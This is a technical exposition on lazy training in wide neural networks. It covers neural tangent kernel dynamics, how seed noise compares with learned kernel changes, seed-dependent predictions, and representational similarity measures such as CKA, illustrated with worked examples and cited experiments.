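The running example shows how a network can fit its labels while its weights hardly move. With a very small learning rate, training is effectively continuous in time. Let r_μ = y_μ − f(x_μ) be the remaining error on example μ. In suitable units of time, gradient descent gives

dw_i/dt = (1/√N) a_i Σ r_μ φ′(w_i·x_μ) x_μ,

da_i/dt = (1/√N) Σ r_μ φ(w_i·x_μ),

with the sums over the P training examples. The factor 1/√N comes from the scaling of the output, and nothing else on the right grows or shrinks with N.

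How far the weights move depends on the total error accumulated over training. While the NTK is constant, the vector of errors at time t is e^{−Kt} r(0), where K is the P × P matrix of NTK values. Integrating this over all of training gives R = K⁻¹ r(0). Since K approaches a fixed matrix as N grows, R does not grow with N. Each hidden weight vector w_i and each output weight therefore moves by order 1/√N.

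To first order, the output at x changes by

Δf(x) = (1/√N) Σ [Δa_i φ(w_i·x) + a_i φ′(w_i·x) (Δw_i·x)],

where the sum now runs over the neurons. Each term contains a movement of order 1/√N and the output scaling 1/√N, so each neuron contributes order 1/N. If the contributions had random signs, they would largely cancel and leave a total of order 1/√N. They do not cancel, because gradient descent moves every weight in the direction that reduces the error. For instance, Δw_i is proportional to a_i, so its contribution contains a_i², which is never negative. The N contributions therefore add up to order 1. Inserting the movements into the formula gives Δf(x) = Σ R_μ K(x, x_μ), with the sum over the training examples.

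Suppose a wide network of ReLU neurons is trained on a single example, with an input x of length 1, a label of 1 and a starting output of 0. K(x, x) is close to 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so the error decays as e^{−t} and the accumulated error R is 1. The hidden weights of each neuron that is active on x move by a_i/√N in the direction of x. For N = 10,000 that is typically about 0.01, while w_i itself has length 28 if the input is an image with 784 pixels. Together, the hidden weights of all 10,000 neurons form a vector of length 2,800, which moves by 0.71, and this distance is the same at any large width. The output rises from 0 to 1, and the hidden weights and output weights each contribute half of the rise.

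### The learned change and the difference between seeds

Each activation changes by order 1/√N, and in their proof Jacot and colleagues bound the change in the NTK by the same order. The feature kernel changes by only order 1/N. A neuron's hidden weights move in proportion to a_i, which is negative as often as positive, so a given error signal makes some neurons respond more strongly and others less strongly. These N changes have size 1/√N and random signs, so they mostly cancel when averaged, leaving a change of order 1/N. The terms quadratic in the weight movements do not cancel, but they are also of order 1/N, as is the effect of the output weights changing during training.

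With one training example, one can follow this change directly. For ReLU and an input of length 1, the equations of motion give

dΦ(x, x)/dt = (2/N) r f(x) and df(x)/dt = K(x, x) r.

With K(x, x) close to 1, Φ(x, x) therefore changes by (y² − f₀²)/N over training, where f₀ is the starting output. For a label of 1 and a starting output of 0, the change is 0.0001 at N = 10,000. Before training, the same entry varies between seeds with standard deviation 1.118/√N = 0.011, more than 100 times the change from training. The learned part of the feature kernel also shrinks faster than this seed noise as the network widens.

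Training also has little effect on the CKA between A and B. Before training, the CKA is below 1 by about (1 + D)/N, where D is the effective dimension. This gap depends on the square of the difference between the two tables. That difference is of order 1/√N and training changes it by order 1/N, so the gap changes only by order N^(−3/2). At N = 10,000, training changes an already small gap by roughly 1%.

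The seed noise persists during training. *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (2023) points out that the NTK is static in the lazy limit, so its variance over random starting weights stays constant. An experimenter can see the learned change by comparing A after training with A before training, because both tables contain the same seed noise. In a comparison of A with B, the difference in seed noise would hide the change.

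Bordelon and Pehlevan give the orders of both quantities for a general output scale γ, in terms of the ratio γ₀ = γ/√N. For small γ₀, the kernels change during training by an amount proportional to γ₀², which is γ²/N. At large finite width, the kernels of networks with different seeds scatter around a common value by order 1/√N. Dividing the learned change by the seed noise gives a signal-to-noise ratio of order

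γ²/√N.

In the running example, γ = 1 and this is 1/√N, which agrees with the calculation above. For general γ, the same calculation with one training example gives a change of γ²(y² − f₀²)/N, as long as the change is small. The orders of magnitude for N = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, are as follows.

| γ | γ₀ | Learned change, γ²/N | Seed noise, 1/√N | Ratio, γ²/√N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
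| 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |

At γ = 10, the learned change and the seed noise are both about 0.01. If γ grew as N^(1/4), the two would remain comparable at every width while both went to zero, so training would still be lazy in the limit. Lazy training therefore does not guarantee that the learned change is smaller than the seed noise unless γ also grows more slowly than N^(1/4) or stays constant, as in the usual NTK scaling. Constant factors can matter in practice. For example, Bordelon and Pehlevan find that the relative change in the NTK grows in proportion to the number of layers.

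### Measured movement

Lee and colleagues measured how much each weight matrix and each kernel changed during training, relative to its starting size, in ReLU networks with three hidden layers. They trained networks of different widths on 128 MNIST images of handwritten digits for 131,072 steps of gradient descent.

| Quantity | Relative change as width N grows |
|---|---|
| Weights into the first hidden layer, and output weights | 1/√N |
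| Weights between hidden layers | 1/N |
| NTK | at most 1/√N, closer to 1/N |
| Feature kernel of the last hidden layer | at most 1/√N, closer to 1/N |

The weights between hidden layers have a smaller relative change because there are more of them. An N × N matrix of standard Gaussian weights has an initial Frobenius norm of about N, while the input and output matrices have norms proportional to √N. Each matrix moves a distance during training that does not grow with N. Lee and colleagues repeated the measurement with tanh networks and with ReLU networks that had a single hidden layer.

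Lee and colleagues also trained a ReLU network with five hidden layers of 2,048 neurons to separate two classes of images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs. They predicted the course of training from the network's own NTK before training and from the infinite-width NTK, and the network's own NTK gave the better prediction. They explain that training changes the NTK by an amount on the order of 1/N, while its starting value already differs from the infinite-width limit by an amount on the order of 1/√N. At this width, the random draw of starting weights therefore affects the NTK more than training does.

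Jacot and colleagues compared seeds on a small problem with inputs on a circle. They drew 10 networks of width 500 and 10 of width 10,000, and plotted each network's NTK before training and after 200 steps. The average NTK was very similar at the two widths, but the wider networks varied less from seed to seed. Training visibly inflated the NTK at width 500 and left it almost unchanged at width 10,000. The formula (y² − f₀²)/N gives the same inflation for one entry of the feature kernel whenever the label y is larger in magnitude than the starting output f₀. An inflated NTK acts like a higher learning rate, which Jacot and colleagues suggest is one reason their narrower networks converged faster.

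### True labels, random labels and no training

In the infinite-width limit, training changes neither the feature kernel of A nor its NTK, whether the labels are correct or random. The similarity between A and B is therefore the same if B is trained on shuffled labels or not trained at all, so both checks for convergent learning are negative.

This is not because random labels are impossible to fit. When the limiting NTK has only positive eigenvalues on the training inputs, a sufficiently wide network can fit any labels. The two sets of labels then lead to different functions. For a network whose outputs start at 0, Arora and colleagues write the function at the end of training as

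f(x) = Σ K_∞(x, x_μ) β_μ, with β = K_∞⁻¹ y.

The labels y affect the coefficients β but not the kernel. These P coefficients contain what the network has learned about the task, and comparing kernels does not take them into account.

At finite width, random labels usually move the weights farther than correct labels do. The eigenvectors of the NTK table are patterns of values over the training inputs, and training fits patterns with large eigenvalues first. Under the linear approximation, the squared distance the weights travel is the sum of r_k²/λ_k, where r_k is the size of the starting error along the k-th pattern and λ_k is its eigenvalue. Correct labels often lie mostly along patterns with large eigenvalues, whereas random labels spread over all the patterns.

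The eigenvalues can differ greatly. For 512 MNIST digits, Jacot and colleagues found that the largest was 0.0457, for a nearly constant pattern, and the second-largest was 0.00108. An error along the second pattern therefore takes 42 times as long to reduce by a given factor as an error of the same size along the first, and removing it adds 42 times as much to the squared distance. So a narrow lazy network's kernel after training on correct labels might differ measurably from its kernel after training on shuffled labels. For a fixed training set, this difference disappears as the width grows.

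### Whether lazy networks learn features

St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, dispute the usual description of networks in this limit as learning no features. They agree that each hidden neuron's activation stays close to its starting value, but they find that in highly overparameterized ReLU networks, the changes across the whole last hidden layer, taken together, do not vanish. They support this by proving that the layer's activations do not stay constant, and they argue that the division between lazy training and feature learning may be too simple.

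The running example is consistent with their observation. With one training example, each active neuron's activation on x changes by a_i/√N. The squares of these changes add up to about 1/2, so the vector of changes has norm about 0.71 at any large width. Jacot and colleagues had already noted this "significant collective effect", which explains how training the hidden weights can influence the output even though no single activation changes much.

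The disagreement comes from what each side counts as a feature. Hanin and Nica write that infinitely wide networks learn no features in the sense that the kernel and its feature map do not depend on the training data. Yang and Hu use a similar criterion, based on whether activations and feature kernels change by an amount that does not vanish in the infinite-width limit. St-Arnaud and colleagues instead measure the total change in the layer's activations, without dividing by the size of the layer. At N = 10,000, the vector of changes has norm 0.71, and the vector of activations has norm 71. As N grows, the total change stays the same, but it shrinks as 1/√N relative to the activations.

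St-Arnaud and colleagues also prove that the correlation between the features of two data points changes during training. At finite width N, this is compatible with a change of order 1/N in the feature kernel. The result would contradict the usual account only if the change remained when averaged over more and more neurons.

St-Arnaud and colleagues ask how a network can generalize to new data if it has extracted no features. Experiments by Arora and colleagues suggest that a suitable fixed kernel can achieve much of this generalization. They computed the exact NTK of an infinitely wide convolutional network with 11 layers and used it to classify CIFAR-10 images with 77% accuracy, only 5 or 6 percentage points below finite networks of the same kind trained without extras such as batch normalization. Chizat and Bach had argued that the kernel regime may be too simple to explain the success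 of deep learning, and Arora and colleagues present their result partly as a reply. The remaining gap is compatible with both views. The kernel is fixed before any labels are used, so good accuracy is not evidence that the hidden layers learned features.

Under either definition of features, learning does not explain the similarity between seeds. If features are what the averaged kernel describes, A and B learn none in the limit, and their agreement comes from averaging over random neurons and from the shared inputs and architecture. If we instead drop the factor 1/N and consider the total Σ φ(w_i·x)², training on a single example changes this total by y² − f₀², which does not vanish. But the totals of A and B differ by order √N before training, and that difference remains afterward, so the learned change is far too small to account for the similarity.

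The learned change also differs between A and B. With a label of 1, it is 1 − f₀², where the starting output f₀ varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of about 0.71. The change therefore averages 0.5 over seeds, with a standard deviation of about 0.71, and is negative in some networks. Each neuron's change is proportional to its output weight a_i, which was drawn independently in each network. The hidden layer does change collectively, but A and B only have to share the effect of that change on the outputs at the training inputs, where both must reach the same labels.

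## Why two lazily trained networks still give different predictions

A and B can give different outputs at inputs outside the training set even if they share the same NTK, because each network starts as a different random function and lazy training removes only part of that function. The difference remains even at infinite width.

### The trained function

With squared error, lazy training changes the output at x by Σ R_μ K_∞(x, x_μ), where R = K_∞⁻¹ r(0) is the accumulated error. In terms of the starting errors, the trained function is

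f(x) = f₀(x) + Σ q_μ(x) (y_μ − f₀(x_μ)), with q(x) = K_∞⁻¹ k(x),

where f₀ is the network's function before training and k(x) is the list of the P values K_∞(x, x_μ). The coefficient q_μ(x) determines how strongly the starting error on example μ affects the output at x, and it is the same for every seed. Separating the labels from the initial outputs gives

f(x) = Σ q_μ(x) y_μ + [f₀(x) − Σ q_μ(x) f₀(x_μ)].

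The first sum is kernel regression on the labels, which does not depend on the seed. The bracket is the random initial function f₀ at x minus the value that the same kernel method would predict there from the values of f₀ at the training inputs. This difference is zero at every training input. Elsewhere, it is the part of f₀ that its values at the training inputs do not determine, and it does not depend on the labels.

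Lee and colleagues derive the distribution of f(x) over seeds. At infinite width, the initial outputs are jointly Gaussian with mean 0 and covariance S, the NNGP kernel. The trained output is a constant plus a linear combination of these initial outputs, so it is Gaussian too, with

mean = Σ q_μ(x) y_μ,

variance = S(x, x) − 2 Σ q_μ(x) S(x, x_μ) + Σ q_μ(x) q_ν(x) S(x_μ, x_ν).

The last sum runs over all pairs of training examples. The same formulas hold at any time t during training if K_∞⁻¹(I − e^{−K_∞t}) replaces K_∞⁻¹ in q, where I is the identity matrix.

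To test this, Lee and colleagues trained 100 tanh networks from different seeds on 128 examples. Each network had three hidden layers of 8,192 neurons. They recorded the outputs along a straight line between two training inputs from different classes. The mean and variance of these outputs across the 100 networks followed the formulas closely throughout training.

If only the output weights train, the NNGP kernel replaces the NTK in q. The distribution over seeds is then the Bayesian posterior, which describes the remaining uncertainty about a function drawn from the NNGP prior once its values at the training inputs are known. Lee and colleagues point out that this interpretation generally fails when all the weights train, although the spread between seeds looked similar in their experiment.

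### One training input and one test input

Take one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, with activations multiplied by √2, and two perpendicular inputs of length 1. The network trains on x₁ with label y, and x is the test input. For each input with itself, the NNGP kernel is 1 and the NTK is 2, and between the two inputs both are 0.318. The single coefficient is therefore q = 0.318/2 = 0.159, which gives

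mean = 0.159 y,

variance = 1 − 2 × 0.159 × 0.318 + 0.159² × 1 = 0.924.

The standard deviation of the predictions at x across seeds is 0.96. For a label of 1, this is six times the average prediction, and about 49% of pairs of seeds give predictions with opposite signs at x. The variance was 1 at both x and x₁ before training, and training reduces it to 0 at x₁ but by less than 8% at x.

Inputs closer to x₁ have a smaller spread, as the same calculation shows for other angles.

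| Angle between x and x₁ | NNGP kernel | NTK | Mean prediction for y = 1 | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 10° | 0.985 | 1.915 | 0.958 | 0.17 |
| 30° | 0.881 | 1.603 | 0.801 | 0.48 |
| 60° | 0.609 | 0.942 | 0.471 | 0.81 |
| 90° | 0.318 | 0.318 | 0.159 | 0.96 |

More training data reduces the spread only as far as it helps determine the initial function at x. With 100 training inputs of length 1, all perpendicular to one another and to x, the standard deviation at x is still 0.83.

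### Removing the initial output

An experimenter can remove the random term by training the difference

g(x) = f(x; θ) − f(x; θ₀)

in place of f. The starting weights θ₀ stay fixed in the second term, so the gradients and the NTK are the same as before. Since g is zero everywhere at the start, the bracket in the trained function disappears, leaving only kernel regression on the labels. In the infinite-width limit, A and B then give the same prediction at every input.

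In *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022) give a reason for subtracting the network's initial output, f₀. Without the subtraction, a lazy network has to fit the shifted labels y_μ − f₀(x_μ), which amounts to adding seed-dependent noise to the labels.

The subtraction matters even more when a small output scale γ makes the network lazy. The initial output is proportional to 1/γ, so the standard deviation in the example is 0.96/γ, which grows without limit as γ goes to zero. A larger γ shrinks the random term, and training stays lazy as long as γ is much smaller than √N. Arora and colleagues similarly multiply the output by a small constant in their theorem on ReLU networks, so that the trained network comes close to the kernel method without any subtraction.

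Averaging the predictions of M networks with different seeds also reduces the random term, but only by a factor of √M. With 20 networks, the standard deviation in the example falls from 0.96 to 0.21.

### Seed noise in the NTK

At finite width, A and B still differ after the subtraction because their NTKs are not exactly equal. In the example with perpendicular inputs, each network now predicts

g(x) = y K(x, x₁)/K(x₁, x₁),

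where K is its own NTK, and the small change in K during training is ignored. The standard deviation over seeds is 0.948/√N for the top of this fraction and 3.46/√N for the bottom. The two tend to err in the same direction, which cancels part of the noise, and to leading order the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.45|y|/√N. For a label of 1 this is 0.045 at N = 100, more than a quarter of the average prediction, and 0.0045 at N = 10,000. At the larger width, the random initial function would have contributed over 200 times as much.

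Noise in the NTK also makes some seeds learn faster than others. The remaining error on the training example is y e^{−K(x₁, x₁)t}, and to leading order its standard deviation across seeds is

(3.46/√N) |y| t e^{−2t}.

This is zero at the start, when every network has the same error y, and returns to zero once every network has fitted the label. It peaks at t = 1/2. For N = 100 and y = 1, the peak is 0.064, and the average remaining error at that point is about 0.37.

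Bordelon and Pehlevan extend this calculation to any number of examples in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*. They split the errors along the eigenvectors of the limiting NTK table. Let λ_k be the k-th eigenvalue and E_k(t) = y_k e^{−λ_k t} the error along the k-th eigenvector at infinite width, where y_k is the part of the labels along it. If δ_km is the deviation of a network's NTK from its limit, written in the same eigenvectors, then to leading order the network's extra error ε_k follows

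dε_k/dt = −λ_k ε_k − Σ δ_km E_m(t),

with the sum over m. Multiplying this by the same equation for eigenvector l at time s, and averaging over seeds, gives the variance equation for the lazy limit:

(∂/∂t + λ_k)(∂/∂s + λ_l) C_kl(t, s) = Σ V_{km,ln} E_m(t) E_n(s),

where the sum runs over m and n. C_kl(t, s) is N times the covariance over seeds between the error along eigenvector k at time t and the error along eigenvector l at time s. V_{km,ln}, which does not change during training, is N times the covariance between δ_km and δ_ln.

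The eigenvectors do not evolve separately. Suppose all the labels lie along eigenvector m. At infinite width, the error along any other eigenvector k is then always zero, but a finite network has the error

ε_k(t) = −δ_km y_m (e^{−λ_m t} − e^{−λ_k t})/(λ_k − λ_m).

This error grows from zero and then fades, so for a while A and B make different mistakes in directions unrelated to the labels.

Bordelon and Pehlevan tested the equation on 500 ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, trained on 10 random inputs. They subtracted the initial output and set the output scale γ₀ = γ/√N to 0.05, so γ was 0.5. At this scale, learning changes the kernels by order γ₀² = 0.0025, while the seed noise is of order 0.1, so this was mainly a test of the seed noise. The equation predicted the variance over the 500 networks well, both along individual eigenvectors and in total over the training inputs.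 Because the variances also depend on the gaps between eigenvalues and on the covariance of the NTK noise, they did not simply follow the order of the eigenvalues.

The networks' predictions still differ at test inputs after training. Bordelon and Pehlevan trained 1,000 tanh networks of width 256 on a single example and measured their predictions at a test input whose cosine with the training input was 0.5. The variance across networks went to zero at the training input but not at the test input.

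### When seed noise dominates the test error

For a general training set, write δK for the difference between a network's NTK and the limiting NTK. With the initial output subtracted, an expansion by Atanasov and colleagues gives the leading deviation of the final prediction from its infinite-width value, which in the present notation is

Σ β_μ [δK(x, x_μ) − Σ q_ν(x) δK(x_ν, x_μ)], with β = K_∞⁻¹ y.

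The outer sum runs over μ and the inner sum over ν. The deviation is of order 1/√N for a fixed training set. If the noise only multiplies the whole NTK by a constant, the deviation is zero, because the constant changes only the speed of training. Other noise can have a large effect, because computing β divides each part of the labels by its eigenvalue, so the parts along small eigenvalues amplify the noise. The cosine between two NTK tables depends mostly on the large eigenvalues, so it can be very close to 1 even when the predictions differ noticeably.

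Atanasov and colleagues measured the effect on test error. They trained ReLU networks, most with two hidden layers, to learn polynomials of degree 1 to 4 on a sphere in 10 dimensions, and subtracted each network's initial output. For every combination of polynomial, width, output scale and training set size, they trained 400 networks, one for each pairing of 20 random training sets with 20 seeds.

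The lazy networks always had a higher test error than the infinite-width NTK. Averaging the predictions of 20 seeds brought the error close to that of the NTK, so most of the gap came from differences between seeds, and drawing a different training set mattered much less.

The share of the test error due to the seed grew with the number of training examples P, and reached one half at a value of P roughly proportional to √N. In this task, the infinite-width test error falls as 1/P² and the variance from the seed is of order 1/N, so the two are comparable when P is of order √N, which is far fewer examples than neurons. This exponent depends on the task. If the infinite-width error falls as P^−β, Atanasov and colleagues expect the crossover at P of order N^(1/β), which would be of order N for β = 1. A width that makes two seeds agree closely on a small training set may therefore be too small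 for a larger one, even though predictions are closer to the right answer on average.

Atanasov and colleagues also compared three ways of combining seeds, using networks of width 100 and a linear target. They averaged the networks' predictions, averaged the final NTKs before running kernel regression once, or averaged features computed from the square root of each final NTK. For lazy networks, averaging the NTKs or the features gave a clearly lower test error than averaging the predictions, as expected if noise in the NTK causes the error. Each prediction contains the inverse of the NTK table, so averaging the predictions leaves an error that averaging the tables before inverting can largely avoid.

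### Which kinds of agreement the limit guarantees

In the infinite-width limit, A and B have the same NTK, so they use the same rule to turn starting errors at the training inputs into output changes at other inputs. Those changes are guaranteed to match only if the starting errors also match, as they do after the subtraction. Without the subtraction, the starting errors include the random initial outputs, so the changes during training differ between seeds. The full predictions differ more because they also include the initial output at the test input.

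For the perpendicular inputs and a label of 1, the standard deviations across seeds are as follows.

| Quantity | Average over seeds | Standard deviation, N = 10,000 | Standard deviation, infinite width |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTK entry K(x, x₁) | 0.318 | 0.0095 | 0 |
| Learned correction at x, initial output subtracted | 0.159 | 0.0045 | 0 |
| Change in output at x during training, no subtraction | 0.159 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
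| Full prediction at x, no subtraction | 0.159 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

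## Lazy networks that are not wide

In the networks considered so far, training was lazy because the layers were wide. To test whether laziness or width makes A and B similar, an experimenter can train narrow networks lazily. In general, narrow lazy networks do not show this similarity, so laziness alone does not produce it.

### Laziness at any width

Chizat and colleagues give a criterion for laziness that does not mention width. Write h(θ) for the list of a model's outputs on the training inputs and y for the labels. With squared error, training is lazy if

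κ = ‖h(θ₀) − y‖ ‖D²h(θ₀)‖ / ‖Dh(θ₀)‖²

is much smaller than 1. Dh contains the first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, and D²h the second derivatives, which describe how fast the first derivatives change as the weights move. Roughly, κ is the fraction by which the gradients change while the outputs travel to the labels.

Multiplying the output by a constant α multiplies Dh and D²h by α, so the ratio ‖D²h‖/‖Dh‖² falls as 1/α. If the starting output is zero, the starting error stays at ‖y‖ and κ falls as 1/α too. If it is not zero, the starting error grows with α and offsets the fall in the ratio, unless the experimenter subtracts the initial output as before. Chizat and colleagues prove that, when the starting output is zero, the weights move by order 1/α over any fixed training time and stay within order 1/α² of the path they would take under the linear approximation.

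Large starting weights can also make a network lazy. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, multiplying every weight by 10 multiplies the output by 100, which is equivalent to α = 100. The initial output must again stay small. Several results below use the size of the starting weights to control laziness.

A lazy network with only 20 hidden neurons and 784-pixel input images has 15,700 weights, which is plenty for a few hundred training examples. Chizat and colleagues prove that if the linear approximation can produce any outputs on the training set, a large enough α brings the squared error to zero exponentially fast. If the network has too few weights for that, lazy training converges to a local minimum that is generally not the best the network could reach.

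In both cases, the hidden weights barely change during training, so the feature kernel remains an average over 20 random neurons. For an effective dimension of 100, the formula for Gaussian neurons gives an expected CKA between A and B of about 0.17 before and after training, regardless of the labels. At a width of 10,000, it gives 0.99.

A lazy network may learn little about the source of its labels, as Chizat and colleagues showed in a small experiment. They generated labels with a three-neuron network that took two-dimensional inputs. Training from small initial weights recovered the directions of the three neurons. When the initial weights were large, training reached nearly zero loss but moved the weights only slightly and did not recover those directions. With 100-dimensional inputs, the test error rose with the scale of the initial weights until it leveled off at the error of the linear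 approximation.

### The same function with different kernels

In a linear network, one can compute exactly how two networks with the same function can differ inside. Let the output be f(x) = W₂W₁x, so that the hidden activations are W₁x, and let the task be to reproduce the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). Network A has W₁ = W₂ = I. For network B, insert diag(2, 1/2) between the layers and undo it in the readout:

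W₁ = diag(2, 1/2), W₂ = diag(1/2, 2).

Both networks compute the identity function, on these two inputs and on every other. Leaving out the factor 1/N, which does not affect a cosine, A's feature kernel is diag(1, 1) and B's is diag(4, 1/4). The cosine between the two tables, without centering, is

(4 + 1/4) / (√2 × √(16 + 1/16)) = 0.75.

With only two inputs, centering would hide the difference. Adding the inputs (−1, 0) and (0, −1) makes the mean activations zero, and the CKA is then also 0.75.

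The NTKs differ too. *From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for the NTK of a two-layer linear network, with separate entries for each output. For A, the entry pairing each input with itself is 2 at both outputs. For B, these entries for the two inputs are 4.25 and 0.5 at the first output, and 8 and 4.25 at the second. If both networks were now trained on new labels, they would learn at different speeds, and their outputs would differ during training.

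Network B is a realistic case. A lazy network with two inputs and two hidden neurons keeps the four random numbers it started with in W₁. If these are independent standard Gaussians, W₁ is more lopsided than B in 47% of draws, meaning that it stretches one direction more than four times as much as the perpendicular one.

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derive every pair of weight matrices with which a two-layer linear network reaches the lowest possible training error, assuming that the hidden layer is not a bottleneck. Across these solutions, the hidden activations can be almost anything. In one illustration, they choose weights for which the hidden activations of the training items form the shape of an elephant, while the outputs remain correct.

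The kernel becomes unique only under further conditions. If the weights must also have the smallest possible sum of squares, the training data determine the whole kernel, although the activations can still differ by a rotation. Minimizing the squared activations plus the squared readout weights also gives a unique kernel, but generally a different one.

A and B can therefore fit the same labels without having similar kernels. Conversely, two very wide lazy networks, one trained on correct labels and one on shuffled labels, have the same kernel but compute different functions.

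Braun and colleagues also report that robustness to noise in the weights makes the kernel reflect the task, whereas robustness to input noise and low generalization error do not. The two-input example helps explain why. If independent noise of variance σ² is added to every weight, the expected squared error over the two inputs is, to leading order, 8σ² for A and 17σ² for B, because B's large weights amplify the noise in the other layer.

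### How the starting weights select a kernel

Gradient descent reaches only some of these solutions, and the starting weights determine which. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, solve the training of the same kind of network for inputs that are uncorrelated and vary equally in all directions. A singular value decomposition USVᵀ splits the task into separate directions, each with a strength s. After training,

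W₁ = Q√S Vᵀ and W₂ = U√S Q⁻¹,

where Q is an invertible matrix. It cancels in the product W₂W₁, so the function does not depend on it. The feature kernel, however, contains W₁ᵀW₁ = V√S QᵀQ √S Vᵀ.

Saxe and colleagues show that Q is close to a rotation if the starting weights are small. QᵀQ is then close to the identity, and W₁ᵀW₁ is close to VSVᵀ, which depends only on the task. This is also the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Two networks that start from different small weights therefore end with nearly identical kernels. If the starting weights are large, two seeds can learn the same function with different values of QᵀQ, as A and B do in the example.

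A conservation law explains the role of the starting weights. With very small training steps, W₁W₁ᵀ and W₂ᵀW₂ change by exactly the same amount at every moment. Their difference,

C = W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂,

keeps its starting value throughout training. For A it is zero, and for B it is diag(3.75, −3.75). Starting weights of about 0.01 make C of order 0.0001, so training from such weights can never lead to B.

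Along a single direction, let a and b be the weights in the two layers. After training, ab = s, while a² − b² still has its starting value m. Solving for a² gives

a² = (m + √(m² + 4s²))/2.

When m = 0, this equals s. When s = 1, it equals 4 for m = 3.75 and 1/4 for m = −3.75, which are the two entries of B's kernel.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, prove a general version for linear autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input. At the end of training, the squared stretches of the hidden layer relative to a reference solution equal (λ + √(λ² + 4))/2, where λ ranges over the eigenvalues of the starting C. If the starting weights are random and independent, two runs almost surely have a CKA below 1, and more data does not remove the gap. As the number of examples grows, the two runs come to use the same subspace of activation patterns, but they stretch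 its directions differently.

Weight decay, which penalizes the sum of squared weights, removes this freedom. In the example, the sum of squares is 4 for A and 8.5 for B, so the penalty favors A. Tying the layers with W₂ = W₁ᵀ has the same effect, because it forces C to be zero.

Shi and colleagues tested this by training linear autoencoders on training sets of different sizes, with a new training set for every run. Under plain gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs of runs at any finite size met their criteria for agreement on distances, CKA or nearest neighbors. With infinite data, none of 500 pairs did. With weight decay, tied layers or small starting weights, runs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples on. Under plain gradient descent, the median ratio of the largest to the smallest squared stretch was 4.66, and the theorem gives 4.67.

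Shi and colleagues' experiments with image networks support the theorem less clearly. These networks ended in a linear layer split into two matrices, and the experiments compared the nine activations between the matrices. When the split layer was trained by an approximation to gradient flow, imbalance between its matrices made distances differ more between runs. Weight decay removed the corresponding excess in networks trained with momentum. But contrary to the prediction, nearest neighbors agreed in all 96 pairs trained on 250,000 images without weight decay, and small starting weights helped less than expected. Finite steps and momentum change C during training, so the conservation law holds only approximately in ordinary networks.

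Randomness also fades at small starting weights in a theory that does not assume a linear network. van Rossem and Saxe (2024), in *When Representations Align*, follow two training inputs, x₁ and x₂, whose hidden activations are close together. They treat the map from input to hidden layer and the map from hidden layer to output as flexible smooth functions, and approximate both as linear near the two points. The final squared distance between the activations is then

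R/2 + √(R²/4 + T²).

T is the product of the distance between the inputs, the distance between their labels, and a constant that depends on how fast the two maps learn. R, which depends on the random start, is the squared distance between the inputs times the difference between the two maps' initial squared stretches, with the second squared stretch weighted by the maps' relative learning speed. The formula for a² is the same, with R in place of m and T in place of s.

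Suppose that T = 1 and that R is positive for seed A and equally large but negative for seed B.

| Size of R | Final squared distance in A | Final squared distance in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.005 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 1.62 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 100.01 | 0.01 |

The initial stretches grow tenfold from each row to the next. Van Rossem and Saxe tested the theory on deep networks of several architectures, including one with 20 layers of 500 leaky ReLU neurons. After they fitted two constants for each network, the theory closely matched how the networks trained. The theory fails at very large starting weights because the activations begin too far apart for the linear approximation. The tests therefore support the first row better than the last.

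### Why width removes the difference

The number of neurons, N, explains why lazy networks from different seeds had nearly the same kernel in the earlier results but not in these. In a lazy linear network, W₁ stays close to its random initialization, and the feature kernel on the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), which is (1/N) W₁ᵀW₁, concentrates on the identity as N grows.

The larger eigenvalue of this table is typically about 14 times the smaller one with two hidden neurons, and about 1.02 times with 10,000. A wide network could still have a kernel like diag(4, 1/4), but a random draw of that many neurons almost never produces one.

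Wide lazy networks reach similar kernels from different seeds, and so do networks with small starting weights, but an example from Saxe and colleagues shows that the two kinds of network reach different kernels. A linear network learns the properties of four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Each has one property of its own, and the canary and the salmon also share the ability to move. Suppose the inputs are perpendicular and equally long, so the canary's input is no more similar to the salmon's than to the oak's or the rose's. The task has one direction of strength √3, for what the animals have in common, and three of strength 1. When training starts from small weights, the activations for the canary and the salmon end with a cosine of (√3 − 1)/(√3 + 1) ≈ 0.27, and every other pair has a cosine of 0.

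| Linear network | Kernels of A and B | Cosine between canary and salmon |
|---|---|---|
| Large starting weights, few neurons | Different | Random |
| Large starting weights, very many neurons | Nearly equal | Near 0 |
| Small starting weights, enough neurons for the task | Nearly equal | Near 0.27 |

The agreement reflects convergent learning only in the last row. The first two rows assume training is lazy, and in the second row the kernels agree on a table that contains no information about animals.

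Lazy networks differ between seeds when their starting imbalance is uneven across directions. Dominé and colleagues solve the case in which C is a multiple of the identity and the hidden layer is as large as the smaller of the input and output layers. In this case, every seed with the same multiple learns the same kernel, even when training is lazy. If W₁W₁ᵀ exceeds W₂ᵀW₂ by 10 in every direction, the cosine between canary and salmon is 0.009 for all seeds. Dominé and colleagues also point out that a difference in scale between the layers can make training lazy even when the weights are small overall, so what a network will learn cannot be fully predicted from the size of its starting weights.

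### A comparison of lazy and feature-learning networks

CKA can miss the difference between the last two rows of the table. On the four items, the CKA between the identity table of a very wide lazy network and the table learned from small weights is 0.99. Training added only the relation between canary and salmon, which accounts for too little of the learned table's total variation to lower the score much.

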